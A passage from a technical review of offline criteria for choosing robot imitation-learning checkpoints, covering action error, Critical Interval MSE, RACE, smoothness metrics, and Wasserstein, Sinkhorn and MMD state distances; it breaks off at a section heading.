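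With three seeds, the uncertainty on the 4.4 points is about ±21, so Kang's result does not establish which version is better. It does show that two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same training runs. In shorter runs of 10,000 steps, selecting by validation loss lowered the encoder version's score by 20 points and the other version's by 2. In Kang's reimplementation, the same rule instead widened the encoder's lead from 6.2 to 10.4 points, so no simple correction would remove the bias.

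Some researchers have responded by no longer using held-out loss to choose a policy. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports that lower test error did not reliably go with higher success, and instead selects the first epoch at which a cloned policy succeeds in all 30 validation rollouts. Running 30 rollouts after each of 140 epochs requires 4,200 scored rollouts per task, which puts the choice at level 5.

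### Action error on a real arm

Cowling's study from October 2026 tested both validation loss and action error using current policies and a physical robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four families of policy on nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. ACT learns by regression on the demonstrated actions. Diffusion Policy produces a chunk of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. SmolVLA and π0.5 start from pretrained vision-and-language models and generate actions with flow matching, a related technique. Cowling compared the offline scores of 82 checkpoints with the outcomes of 930 rollouts.

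For ACT, action error has a rank correlation of −0.88 with success, so checkpoints with lower error tend to succeed more often. But more demonstrations both reduce the error and improve the policy, so error and success would be correlated even if error were otherwise unrelated to success. To test this, Cowling simulated rollouts in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on its number of training episodes. He also computed the correlation among checkpoints trained on the same episodes.

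| Policy | Checkpoints | Correlation of action error with success | 95% range from number of episodes alone | Correlation among checkpoints with equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.95 to −0.82 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.78 to −0.42 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.80 to −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed data | 10 | −0.48 | −0.76 to −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed data | 10 | −0.23 | −0.70 to +0.29 | −0.16 |

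Every observed correlation is within the range that the episode count alone would produce, and none in the last column differs reliably from zero. The last column matters most for choosing from a sweep, because all the candidates usually train on the same demonstrations.

This is still not quite the test that person needs, because the checkpoints in the last column differ mainly in their random seed, which barely changes SmolVLA's error. A success rate from ten rollouts is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest relationship between action error and success. Configurations with different learning rates or network sizes, like those Hussenot and colleagues scored by action error in simulation, may differ far more. Cowling's results indicate that action error is a poor way to choose between seeds, but not how well it separates a good learning rate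 from a terrible one.

Across families, policies with lower action error generally did worse at 200 episodes, where the correlation between action error and success is +0.90 over the five rows of the table. Diffusion Policy on untrimmed data had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The different horizons explain part of this, since ACT's error covers 100 steps and Diffusion Policy's only 24. But SmolVLA and π0.5 both have a horizon of 50 steps and almost equal errors at 200 episodes (4.98 and 5.11), and SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts while π0.5 succeeded in 73%.

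Nearly all of that difference comes from arms that never started moving. SmolVLA left the arm in its rest pose in 47% of its rollouts and untrimmed Diffusion Policy did so in 96%, while ACT and π0.5 always moved. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. A stuck policy can even score well on the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement, when the correct action is to hold still. Among the rollouts in which the arm moved, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often (71% and 73%), and the correlation between SmolVLA's error and its success was −0.81.

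Trimming the idle opening from the training demonstrations raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, yet the improved policy looked slightly worse than before on its own trimmed validation data. Lighting also mattered. Cowling recorded the demonstrations in brighter light than he used for the rollouts, and untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts in a brighter test, against 2 of 50 in dim light. He proposes, but has not yet tried, an offline check that shows the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and tests whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. A practitioner who can run the robot could instead switch each candidate on and watch whether the arm moves.

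All of this evidence comes from one task, one arm and one laboratory, and a policy for a walking robot is unlikely to fail by resting. But held-out action error will have the same blind spot wherever a policy can enter a situation that no demonstration contains.

### Why the loss rises while the actions improve

For ACT, Cowling's held-out loss and action error rise and fall together, because his scoring leaves out the encoder and its penalty. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to fivefold in all 15 combinations of policy and dataset size. Over the same period, the action error stayed roughly level when there were few demonstrations and fell when there were many, by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy.

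Diffusion Policy trains a network to predict the random noise added to a demonstrated chunk of actions. The loss averages the network's error over every noise level, from slight to overwhelming. In flow matching, the network instead predicts the direction from the noisy chunk to the clean one. Neither loss measures error in the finished action, which the policy produces by starting from pure noise and applying the network many times.

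Cowling's explanation is that, after long training, the network corrects almost any noisy input toward an action from its own training data. Suppose the correct action in a held-out frame is 0.53 and the closest training action is 0.50. At a noise level of 0.01, the noisy input lies near 0.53, but the network corrects it to 0.50. Its noise estimate is therefore off by 0.03/0.01 = 3 units, a squared error of 9. A less trained network that barely corrects such an input has a squared error of about 1. Yet the well-trained network's final action is off by only 0.03, while the less trained network's action may be off by much more because its predictions are less precise. The loss heavily penalizes small, confident errors at low noise, even though they may not affect the robot.

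In every one of these runs, the held-out loss reached its minimum 10% of the way through training, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. Practitioners using diffusion or flow-matching policies should therefore run the full generation process and measure the error of the actions it produces.

Language models show a similar mismatch. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning on text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of what a human demonstrator wrote. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further training improved both human ratings and the scores of a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. They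 trained for 16 epochs and chose the final model by its reward-model score. Unlike a practitioner at level 1, they had collected human comparisons to train this substitute for the true reward.

### Checkpoints that have not settled

Even a good criterion can mislead if the checkpoints are not comparable. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 to 10,000 demonstrations to move a chess king between two named squares. They ran each model for 1,000 trials in simulation, which leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points.

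With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest at about 2,000 updates. No model trained for fewer than about 4,000 updates ever succeeded, so choosing the lowest validation loss gives a policy with zero success, although longer training reached 10%. Choosing the lowest action error avoids this mistake, because action error fell steadily throughout training. But after about 79,000 updates, action error was between 22 and 24 millimeters for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. A grasp a few millimeters off the king's axis knocks it over, so an average error of 22 millimeters over whole chunks is a poor measure of accuracy at the moments that decide whether a trial succeeds.

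Kripner and Straka plot the action error of checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate against the success of models that had also gone through a cool-down. During the cool-down, which takes up the last 10% of the updates, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls to zero. This weakens the comparison because the error and the success rate belong to slightly different networks, and the cool-down may have exposed differences that were not yet visible in the error.

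The cool-down had a large effect. With 10,000 demonstrations, one constant-rate checkpoint succeeded in 29% of trials, and the model cooled down from it succeeded in 60%. Continuing at the constant rate for the same number of updates gave 49%. A common explanation is that updates of constant size keep moving the network around a good solution, while smaller ones let it settle. Averaging the weights over the same updates did nearly as well as the cool-down, at 57%, which fits this explanation.

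A checkpoint's rank can therefore depend on when it was saved. Stopping early at the best constant-rate checkpoint would have given a model 18 points below what a cool-down reached. Practitioners should cool down or average every finalist before comparing them. They should also distrust comparisons between the middle and end of a run with a decaying learning rate, because only the last checkpoint has settled. Kripner and Straka trained each setting once, on one simulated task, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

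### What action error is good for

A very high action error is more informative than a low one. Cowling recommends using held-out scores to find broken runs, such as those with a faulty training recipe or the wrong list of episodes, which stand out from the rest of a sweep. These checks need no rollouts and can rule out candidates before anyone tests them on the robot. They require held-out data because Cowling's ACT models had their lowest loss on training episodes when trained on only 12 demonstrations, which was also when they failed most often.

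Action error also helps in deciding when to stop training. ACT came within 2% of its final error after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 steps. With 100 or 200 demonstrations, Diffusion Policy's error fell by about 5% over the second half of training and was still falling at the end, which suggests that those runs were too short.

A plateau in the error is better evidence that a policy is worth testing than that training should stop. Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so he could not check whether success levels off when the error does. In an earlier experiment that he cites, ACT's validation loss changed by only 2% while its success rate in simulation rose by over 15%. In Kripner and Straka's runs, longer training never reduced success by more than the noise in the evaluation. When computing time is plentiful, it is safer to train well past the plateau, finish with a cool-down,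 and keep the last checkpoint.

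## Weighting action errors by their consequences

Several newer criteria are meant to separate harmful action errors from harmless ones without using a reward. Critical Interval MSE counts errors only at the moments that decide whether the task succeeds. The off-manifold norm and RACE compare the policy's actions with the range of actions that demonstrators took in similar states. In its developers' tests, RACE ranked checkpoints far better than plain action error did. But all these criteria have their own settings, and there is no obvious way to choose them without the true reward.

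### Counting only the critical moments

A robot carrying a bottle across a table can lift it higher or lower without harm, so predicted and demonstrated actions differ a lot during the transfer. The transfer also fills much of the recording, while the grasp is brief and leaves little room for variation. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that errors outside the critical intervals are typically 5 to 10 times larger than errors inside them. The average error over a whole episode therefore mostly reflects motion that has little effect on success.

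To compute the score, an AI agent that can inspect images first marks the critical intervals in each held-out demonstration. Its instructions define three kinds: deliberate contact, starting about 5 cm before the gripper touches the object; precise positioning, starting about 10 cm from the target; and any visibly risky stretch, such as handling something fragile. If the demonstrator retries a step, the agent keeps only the last attempt. These general definitions require only the demonstrations, whereas in an earlier version someone looked at failed rollouts before defining the intervals for each task, which requires the judged rollouts of level 3.

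Huang and colleagues then process the predictions as the robot's controller would. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions at every step predicts the action for each timestep several times, from successive observations. Temporal ensembling averages these overlapping predictions (here, up to eight), and the robot executes the average. Measuring the error of a single raw prediction would therefore mean evaluating an action the robot never performs.

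The next step is to allow for small differences in timing. Suppose the demonstrator's gripper commands over four steps are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the policy's are 0, 1, 1, 1. Comparing them step by step gives a mean squared error of 0.25, although the policy only closed the gripper one step early. Dynamic time warping finds the alignment with the lowest error that keeps both sequences in order. With a window of one step, it matches the policy's second command to the demonstrator's third, and the error is zero. The final score is the median error over all critical steps. The median doesn't reflect the size of the worst errors, so a policy that is accurate at 60% of the critical steps and very inaccurate at the rest could still score well.

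The main test used 27 checkpoints of pretrained vision-language-action policies. Of these, 25 were variants of X-VLA with different amounts of data, training lengths, network sizes or fine-tuning methods, which is closer to a real hyperparameter sweep than Cowling's comparison of random seeds. Each checkpoint ran 240 simulated rollouts. Critical Interval MSE had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, against −0.61 for raw squared error. Both measures used the median, so it doesn't explain the difference.

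The difference in regret is larger. Selecting by raw error gives a policy that succeeded in 10.8% of rollouts, while selecting by Critical Interval MSE gives the best policy, π0.5, which succeeded in 53.3%. π0.5 was far ahead of the other policies, but a difference remains when it is excluded, with a regret of 1.2 points for Critical Interval MSE and 17.9 for raw error.

Raw error did worst on the five checkpoints that differed only in how much of the training data they used:

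| Share of training data | Success rate | Rank by success (1 = best) | Rank by raw error (1 = lowest) | Rank by Critical Interval MSE (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 40% | 17.9% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 17.5% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 20.0% | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 18.8% | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Here raw error correlates at +0.90 with success, so choosing the lowest error selects the worst policy. Critical Interval MSE correlates at −0.70. With 240 rollouts, each success rate is uncertain by two or three points, so the order of the last four rows is mostly noise. The only clear difference is that the model with 20% of the data is worse than the others, and its Critical Interval MSE is about 5% higher than theirs.

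Tests on a real arm gave weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues trained diffusion policies on 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of object and environment for each of four tasks. They tested the policies separately with new objects and in new environments, which gave eight comparisons of four policies each. Critical Interval MSE ordered all four policies correctly in four of the eight comparisons, and raw error did so in one. A random order would be correct one time in 24. When the robot had to unplug a charger in new environments, policies with higher error tended to perform better on both measures, with a correlation of +0.40. Different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for that task, so a policy could have a high error merely because it moved in the style of the people who recorded the training demonstrations.

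### Directions the demonstrators never used

The off-manifold norm doesn't need anyone to mark critical moments. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to explain why, on some precise tasks, policies that generate actions in several steps, such as flow-matching policies, beat policies that output an action directly. Validation loss did not explain the difference. On Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires very accurate placement, a transformer trained to output actions directly succeeded 18% of the time with a loss of 0.084. The same architecture trained with flow matching succeeded 68% of the time with a slightly higher loss of 0.089. Using three generation steps instead of one raised the flow policy's success from 6% to 72% but changed the loss by only 0.001.

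To compute the norm for a predicted action a, one finds the k training states closest to the current state and puts the actions recorded there into the columns of a matrix A. The norm is the distance from a to the nearest weighted sum of those columns:

$$\text{off-manifold norm}(a) = \min_c \lVert a - A c \rVert_2$$

Suppose two nearby demonstrations moved the gripper sideways by (1, 0, 0) and forward by (0, 1, 0). Their weighted sums cover the horizontal plane. A prediction of (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) gives a norm of 0.3 because it rises 0.3 above the plane. But (−1, 0, 0) gives a norm of zero, even though it moves the gripper in the opposite direction from the first demonstration. If there are enough neighbors for A to have as many independent columns as the action has dimensions, every prediction gives a norm of zero.

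Pan and colleagues measured the norm in states slightly off the demonstrated path. To reach these states, they added random noise to a demonstrated action and ran it in the simulator, then gave the policy the resulting state. This provides some information about how the policy behaves after a mistake, which held-out demonstrations can't, but it belongs at level 2 because it requires a simulator. On Tool-Hang, the kinds of policy with a low norm were also the most successful. They compared a handful of training methods and did not test whether the norm can be used to choose between checkpoints of one method.

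### RACE: how much deviation the demonstrations allow

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) also compares a prediction with actions recorded in similar states, but it uses those actions to decide how large an error is acceptable. Its score requires only successful held-out trajectories, usually demonstrations, so it works at level 1.

The computation first converts the actions to physical units and splits them into groups, such as the translation and rotation of each hand. For each group, it measures the distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions at every step of a chunk and averages the largest half of these distances. This average is the group's deviation, δ.

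The threshold η is computed from the demonstrations. For each recorded observation, the program finds the k most similar observations in the held-out set, using camera features and the robot's joint positions. It then measures the distances between the action chunks recorded at those observations and sets η to a chosen quantile q of those distances. Suppose the pairwise distances between three neighbors' action chunks at a grasp are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 cm. With q at the median, the threshold is 0.5 cm. In open space, where demonstrators take different routes, it might be 2 cm.

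A deviation within the threshold gets a score of 1, so imitating the demonstrator even more closely earns nothing extra. Beyond the threshold, the score falls exponentially:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left[\frac{\delta}{\eta}-1\right]_+\right)$$

where the brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values become zero. If there are G groups, a formula called a soft minimum combines their scores into one score p for the step:

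$$p = -\log\!\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{-w_g}\right)$$

With one group, p is simply w. The trajectory score multiplies the step scores together as it goes and averages the running product over the T steps:

$$C_t = C_{t-1}\,p_t, \quad C_0 = 1, \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t$$

The table works through a trajectory of five steps with one action group and two policies. Deviations and thresholds are in centimeters.

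| Step | Threshold η | A: deviation | A: p | A: product C | B: deviation | B: p | B: product C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, approach | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, approach | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, grasp | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, carry | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, carry | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

At the grasp, policy A's deviation is three times the threshold, so p = e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Its later predictions are good, but they wouldn't matter if the robot had missed the object, and the running product keeps their contribution low. A's trajectory score is 0.48 and B's is 1, so B ranks higher. Squared error gives the opposite order, with 0.65 for A and 1.83 for B.

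In the same example, if A made its large error at step 5 instead, its score would be 0.83, because four good steps would come before it. This is a weakness, since a robot that drops the object just before the end has failed as completely as one that never picked it up. The soft minimum also penalizes a single bad group less than its name suggests. If one of two groups scores 0 and the other scores 1, p is 0.38. With seven groups, one for each joint of an arm, p is still 0.78 when one joint scores 0 and the rest score 1.

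### How well RACE ranks checkpoints

Kim and colleagues tested the score on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. For each task, they trained a flow-matching policy with ten random seeds, saved 12 checkpoints per run and measured each checkpoint's success over 200 rollouts. They computed the scores from ten held-out demonstrations per task. The table gives averages over the tasks, with regret as a share of the gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints.

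| Criterion | Rank correlation | Regret | Runs with the best checkpoint in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.08 | 75% |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 0.50 | 8% |

They reversed the sign of the errors, so a good criterion has a correlation near +1 here.

Validation loss has a lower average correlation than RACE only because of two of the eight tasks. On the other six, its mean correlation was 0.91, slightly above RACE's 0.87. On a sorting task and a coffee-making task, it was −0.89 and −0.40, while RACE had 0.82 and 0.59. RACE's advantage is therefore mostly that it avoids reversed rankings, which is valuable because someone without success rates can't tell whether validation loss will reverse the ranking on their task.

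The comparison with the off-manifold norm is less fair because Kim and colleagues calculated the norm at recorded states, whereas Pan and colleagues used disturbed states. Kim and colleagues did not compare RACE with Critical Interval MSE.

They also scored the checkpoints against successful rollouts of another policy instead of demonstrations. RACE kept a correlation of about 0.8, while the correlation for validation loss fell below zero. Collecting such rollouts requires someone to recognize success, which is level 3 information. For one of these tests, the appendix lists nearly identical results for two different tasks, probably because of a copying error, so the averages for rollouts are less reliable than those for demonstrations.

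The robot experiments covered two policies, a diffusion policy and π0.5, with three tasks each. Kim and colleagues ran ten checkpoints per task 30 times each, for 1,800 rollouts. For the diffusion policy, rankings by validation loss and squared error had strongly negative correlations with success, while RACE's ranking agreed with success on all three tasks. The off-manifold norm did moderately well, mainly because it separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. For π0.5, the older criteria were moderately useful and RACE was better. However, each task had 20 demonstrations for training and 30 for scoring, and the experiments don't test whether a practitioner with 50 demonstrations would get a better policy by training on most of them.

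A smaller experiment tested whether RACE responds to the consequences of an error. Kim and colleagues took one trained policy for a task that includes putting a lid on a box and added either slight noise to its actions throughout the episode or stronger noise only while the robot aligned the lid. Squared error rose by about 2.5% in both cases. Across 50 rollouts from the same starting scenes, the success rate fell by 4 percentage points with the slight noise and 40 with the stronger noise. The RACE score fell by 1.4% and 52.7%, respectively. Kim and colleagues constructed this case to show that squared error can miss such a difference, and they used only one task, so the result is little evidence of how often real checkpoints differ in this way.

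On four of the simulated tasks, they also removed parts of the score one at a time. The full version had a correlation of 0.76. Replacing the running product with a plain average gave 0.63, and using one fixed threshold for all states gave 0.42. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adapting the threshold to the state.

### Smoothness as a warning sign

Some problems can also be detected from a policy's predictions alone, without comparing them to the demonstrator's actions. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran about 1,700 trials in which an arm with a five-fingered hand unplugged a network cable from one socket and plugged it into another. For each checkpoint they tested, they calculated 67 offline metrics on held-out episodes, including validation loss, many forms of action error, and measures of the predicted hand path.

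With 67 metrics, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so Abbas and colleagues corrected for the number of tests and also required a correlation to keep its sign when they removed any single policy. Only five metrics passed: the mean speed, length, relative length, jerk and spectral power of the predicted path. They passed only for the 21 insertion checkpoints from the iDP3 policy family that the team tested from both starting positions. The five metrics' correlations with insertion success, calculated on values rather than ranks, were between −0.70 and −0.80. Validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success for the same checkpoints.

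The five metrics correlate with one another at 0.82 to 0.99, so they amount to a single measure of smoothness. Smoothness probably matters because when predictions jitter from frame to frame, the hand hovers and misses the socket. No metric tracked success at picking up the connector, perhaps because those failures begin at first contact, which recorded observations can't reproduce. None worked across different kinds of policy either.

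Smoothness should never be the only criterion, because a policy that always predicted no movement would get a perfect score. Cowling's arms that stayed in their rest pose show that this kind of failure is a risk. Smoothness is more useful for eliminating jittery policies from candidates that already move sensibly.

### The criterion has to be tuned too

RACE requires choosing a number of neighbors, a quantile and a number of sampled predictions, and these choices can greatly affect the results. In the worked example, raising the quantile from the median to the maximum moves the threshold at the grasp from 0.5 to 0.9 cm and policy A's score from 0.48 to 0.71. In the experiment that removed parts of the score, setting the quantile to the maximum everywhere reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.31.

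Kim and colleagues report that the correlation, averaged over the eight tasks and three kinds of reference trajectory, is 0.80 with task-specific settings, 0.75 when only the number of neighbors varies by task, and 0.69 when all tasks share the same settings. Their main simulated results also average 0.80, so those results evidently use task-specific settings. Their robot results use task-specific settings as well.

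Neither the paper nor its appendix lists these settings or explains how the authors chose them. If they picked the settings that agreed best with measured success, the selection still relied indirectly on the true success rate. A practitioner with a new task could not repeat that step without measuring success, which RACE is meant to avoid. The reported correlations would also be too high. With ten checkpoints, the rank correlation of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 1/√9 = 0.33, so the best of 20 unrelated scores would typically reach about 0.6. Scores from different RACE settings are closely related, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still matter because each robot task had only ten checkpoints.

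The shared settings are a better guide to what a new user can expect. RACE's correlation of 0.69 would still be well ahead of the off-manifold norm's 0.48 and validation loss's roughly zero, averaged over the same three kinds of reference trajectory. The 0.69 may still be optimistic, because Kim and colleagues don't explain how they chose the shared settings either.

Critical Interval MSE has the same problem in a milder form. Huang and colleagues varied its settings and compared the correlations on the same 27 checkpoints they used in their main test. They report the settings that did best, an average over eight predictions and a timing window of one step. But the choice made little difference. The correlation was still −0.80 without any averaging, and shifting the critical intervals by up to 40% of their length barely changed the correlation. They also kept both settings for the real arm,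 where they changed only which steps of each chunk to score. A practitioner can avoid having to choose the averaging by copying it from the robot's controller.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who train policies on logged data that includes rewards, met this problem earlier. They can estimate a policy's return from the logs, but the estimator is often a neural network with hyperparameters of its own. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a "chicken-and-egg situation". *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) adds that tuning the estimator is not obviously easier than the original problem. Both papers look for estimators that need no tuning.

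For imitation learning, the practical alternative is to tune the criterion's settings on tasks with available success rates, then keep them fixed. This is a level 4 choice as long as the new task isn't used for tuning. A convincing test of RACE would involve tuning its settings on some of the eight tasks and reporting the correlation on the others. Until someone runs that test, RACE's ranking is safer for choosing a few checkpoints to try on the robot than for choosing the final one.

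## Distances between the states visited and the states demonstrated

Action error is measured only on states that the demonstrator reached. A practitioner who can run the policy can also record the states it reaches and compare them with the demonstrated ones, even if nobody scores the episodes. This is level 2 information. Two policies with the same small action error can reach very different states if one policy's errors cancel out while the other's push it steadily to one side. Action error misses this difference because, as Hussenot and colleagues point out, it does not account for the system's dynamics. Cowling's stuck arms are easy to detect by comparing states, because every state in such a rollout is close to the rest pose, while the demonstrations cover the whole route to the basket.

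The main scores for this comparison are the Wasserstein distance, maximum mean discrepancy and the random-network score. All three depend on which states count as similar, and a poor definition of similarity can reverse a ranking.

### The Wasserstein distance and its guarantee

The Wasserstein distance is the quantity that PWIL's greedy reward approximates, the least carrying needed to turn one set of states into the other. Let x₁ to x_N be the states a policy visits and y₁ to y_M the demonstrated states. A plan Γ lists how much weight moves from each x to each y. Each visited state has 1/N to give away and each demonstrated state must receive 1/M:

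$$W = \min_{\Gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j), \qquad \sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}$$

Suppose a state is a single number and the demonstrated states are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Policy A visits 0, 1, 2 and 2. Three of its states match exactly, and the fourth, which has a weight of 1/4, is one unit away from its match, so the distance is 0.25. Policy B stays at 0, so its distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

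The distance limits how much reward the policy can lose, even though nobody knows the reward. Assume that the true reward r depends only on the state and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The weights leaving each visited state add up to 1/N and those arriving at each demonstrated state add up to 1/M, so the same plan gives both average rewards:

$$\Big|\frac{1}{M}\sum_j r(y_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r(x_i)\Big| = \Big|\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,\big(r(y_j)-r(x_i)\big)\Big| \le \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,L\,d(x_i,y_j)$$

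The right-hand side equals L × W for the plan with the smallest average distance. No smaller bound holds for every such reward, because W is the largest gap that a reward with L = 1 can produce. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) explains this theorem, called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. If the reward in the example is the position itself, the demonstrator averages 1.5, A averages 1.25 and B averages 0, so the gaps of 0.25 and 1.5 equal the distances.

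The guarantee is less useful for tasks with a goal. Suppose the reward is 0 up to state 2 and rises to 1 at state 3. L is still 1 and the bound still holds, but A and B both earn nothing, even though A's distance is a sixth of B's. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when a peg drops into its hole, no finite L exists, so there is no bound.

The bound also applies to the average reward per step, not to the return. A walking robot that falls after 300 of 1,000 steps may have visited nearly the same mix of poses as the demonstrator, so its distance is small, but it collects only about 30% of the return. Repeating the last state until the episode reaches full length makes the distance reflect the fall.

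### Choosing what counts as close

Each state could also have a second coordinate that is irrelevant to the task, such as the angle of a joint the robot doesn't need. If the demonstrator and policy B keep it at 0 and policy A keeps it at 2, three of A's states are 2 units from their matches and the fourth is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 away, so A's distance is about 2.06. B's distance is still 1.5, so B ranks above A even though B does nothing.

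The bound still holds, because A's loss of 0.25 is below 2.06, but it is now too loose to be useful. If the reward changes gradually with the chosen distance, a small distance is good evidence that a policy earns nearly as much as the demonstrator. A large distance may only mean that the policy differs from the demonstrator in ways that barely affect the reward.

Measuring the second coordinate in units ten times larger would reduce A's distance to about 0.40 and restore the correct order. Hussenot and colleagues use the Euclidean distance after scaling each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, but this would make the problem in the example worse. The demonstrator never moved the second coordinate, so its standard deviation is zero, and any departure from its demonstrated value would produce an enormous distance. Setting a minimum for the divisor prevents this.

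A practitioner who knows which quantities matter, such as the position of the object relative to its target, can compute the distance using only those quantities. Zhu and colleagues recommend such task-based distances where they are available. Choosing the quantities requires some knowledge of the task but no reward, unless the practitioner tries several sets and keeps the one that agrees best with measured success.

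### The Sinkhorn approximation

Finding the cheapest plan exactly takes time that grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of states. Most researchers therefore use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a penalty to the cost:

$$\min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\, d(x_i,y_j) + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\frac{\Gamma_{ij}}{1/(NM)}$$

The penalty is zero when every visited state spreads its weight evenly over all the demonstrated states, and a larger ε brings the plan closer to this even spread. The algorithm fills a table with the values exp(−d/ε). It rescales the rows to their required sums, then the columns, and repeats until both row and column sums match the required values. With N visited states and N demonstrated states, each pass takes time proportional to N².

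If ε is too small, the algorithm becomes slow and numerically unstable. If it is too large, the distances no longer affect the plan. At the extreme, the plan spreads mass evenly over all pairs of states, and its transport cost is the average distance between them. The table shows this effect in the one-coordinate example, with an added policy C that stays at state 1.

| Policy | States | Wasserstein distance | Sinkhorn cost, very large ε | Corrected Sinkhorn cost |
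|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| A | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Without correction, C has the lowest cost, and the demonstrator has a higher cost than A. The last column subtracts half the cost of moving the policy's states onto themselves and half the cost of moving the demonstrated states onto themselves. The result, known as the Sinkhorn divergence, gives the right order. Zhu and colleagues note that many published methods omit this correction.

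One recommendation is to set the regularization ε on the scale of typical distances, for example the median. Hussenot and colleagues used ε = 5 on all nine of their tasks. If the standardized coordinates were independent, two random states with D coordinates would be about √(2D) apart, which is 4.7 for Hopper (11 coordinates) and 27 for Humanoid (376 coordinates). The same ε therefore blurs the transport plan much more on Hopper. Anyone reusing this setting should score one part of the demonstrations against another, and check that no policy gets a better score by staying still.

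### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, doesn't need a transport plan. It uses a kernel k, a function that is high for similar states and low for different ones, and compares average similarities:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The last term lowers the score when the policy's states resemble the demonstrated ones. The first term raises it when the policy's states resemble each other, so a policy can't do well by repeating one good state. The middle term is the same for every candidate. With the common Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2h²) and a width h of 1, MMD² is 0.05 for policy A, 0.34 for C and 0.64 for B, which is the same ranking as the Wasserstein distance gives.

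MMD and the Wasserstein distance differ for policies that stray far from the demonstrations. If the kernel is so narrow that similarity is practically zero at 10 units, a policy whose states are all 10 units from any demonstrated state gets practically the same MMD as an identical one shifted 100 units away. The Wasserstein distance would be about ten times larger for the second policy. A wider kernel helps MMD separate these two policies but makes it worse at distinguishing policies that are nearly right. MMD also bounds the gap in average reward, but the bound depends on how smooth the reward is with respect to the kernel, which is hard to judge for a real task.

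Generative moment matching imitation learning trains on a reward derived from MMD. It needs a lot of memory because it compares all pairs of states. Arulkumaran and Lillrank report that it used more than 10 gigabytes with common settings, about ten times as much as the other methods. Scoring a finished policy requires these comparisons only once, and a program can do them in batches.

### The random-network score

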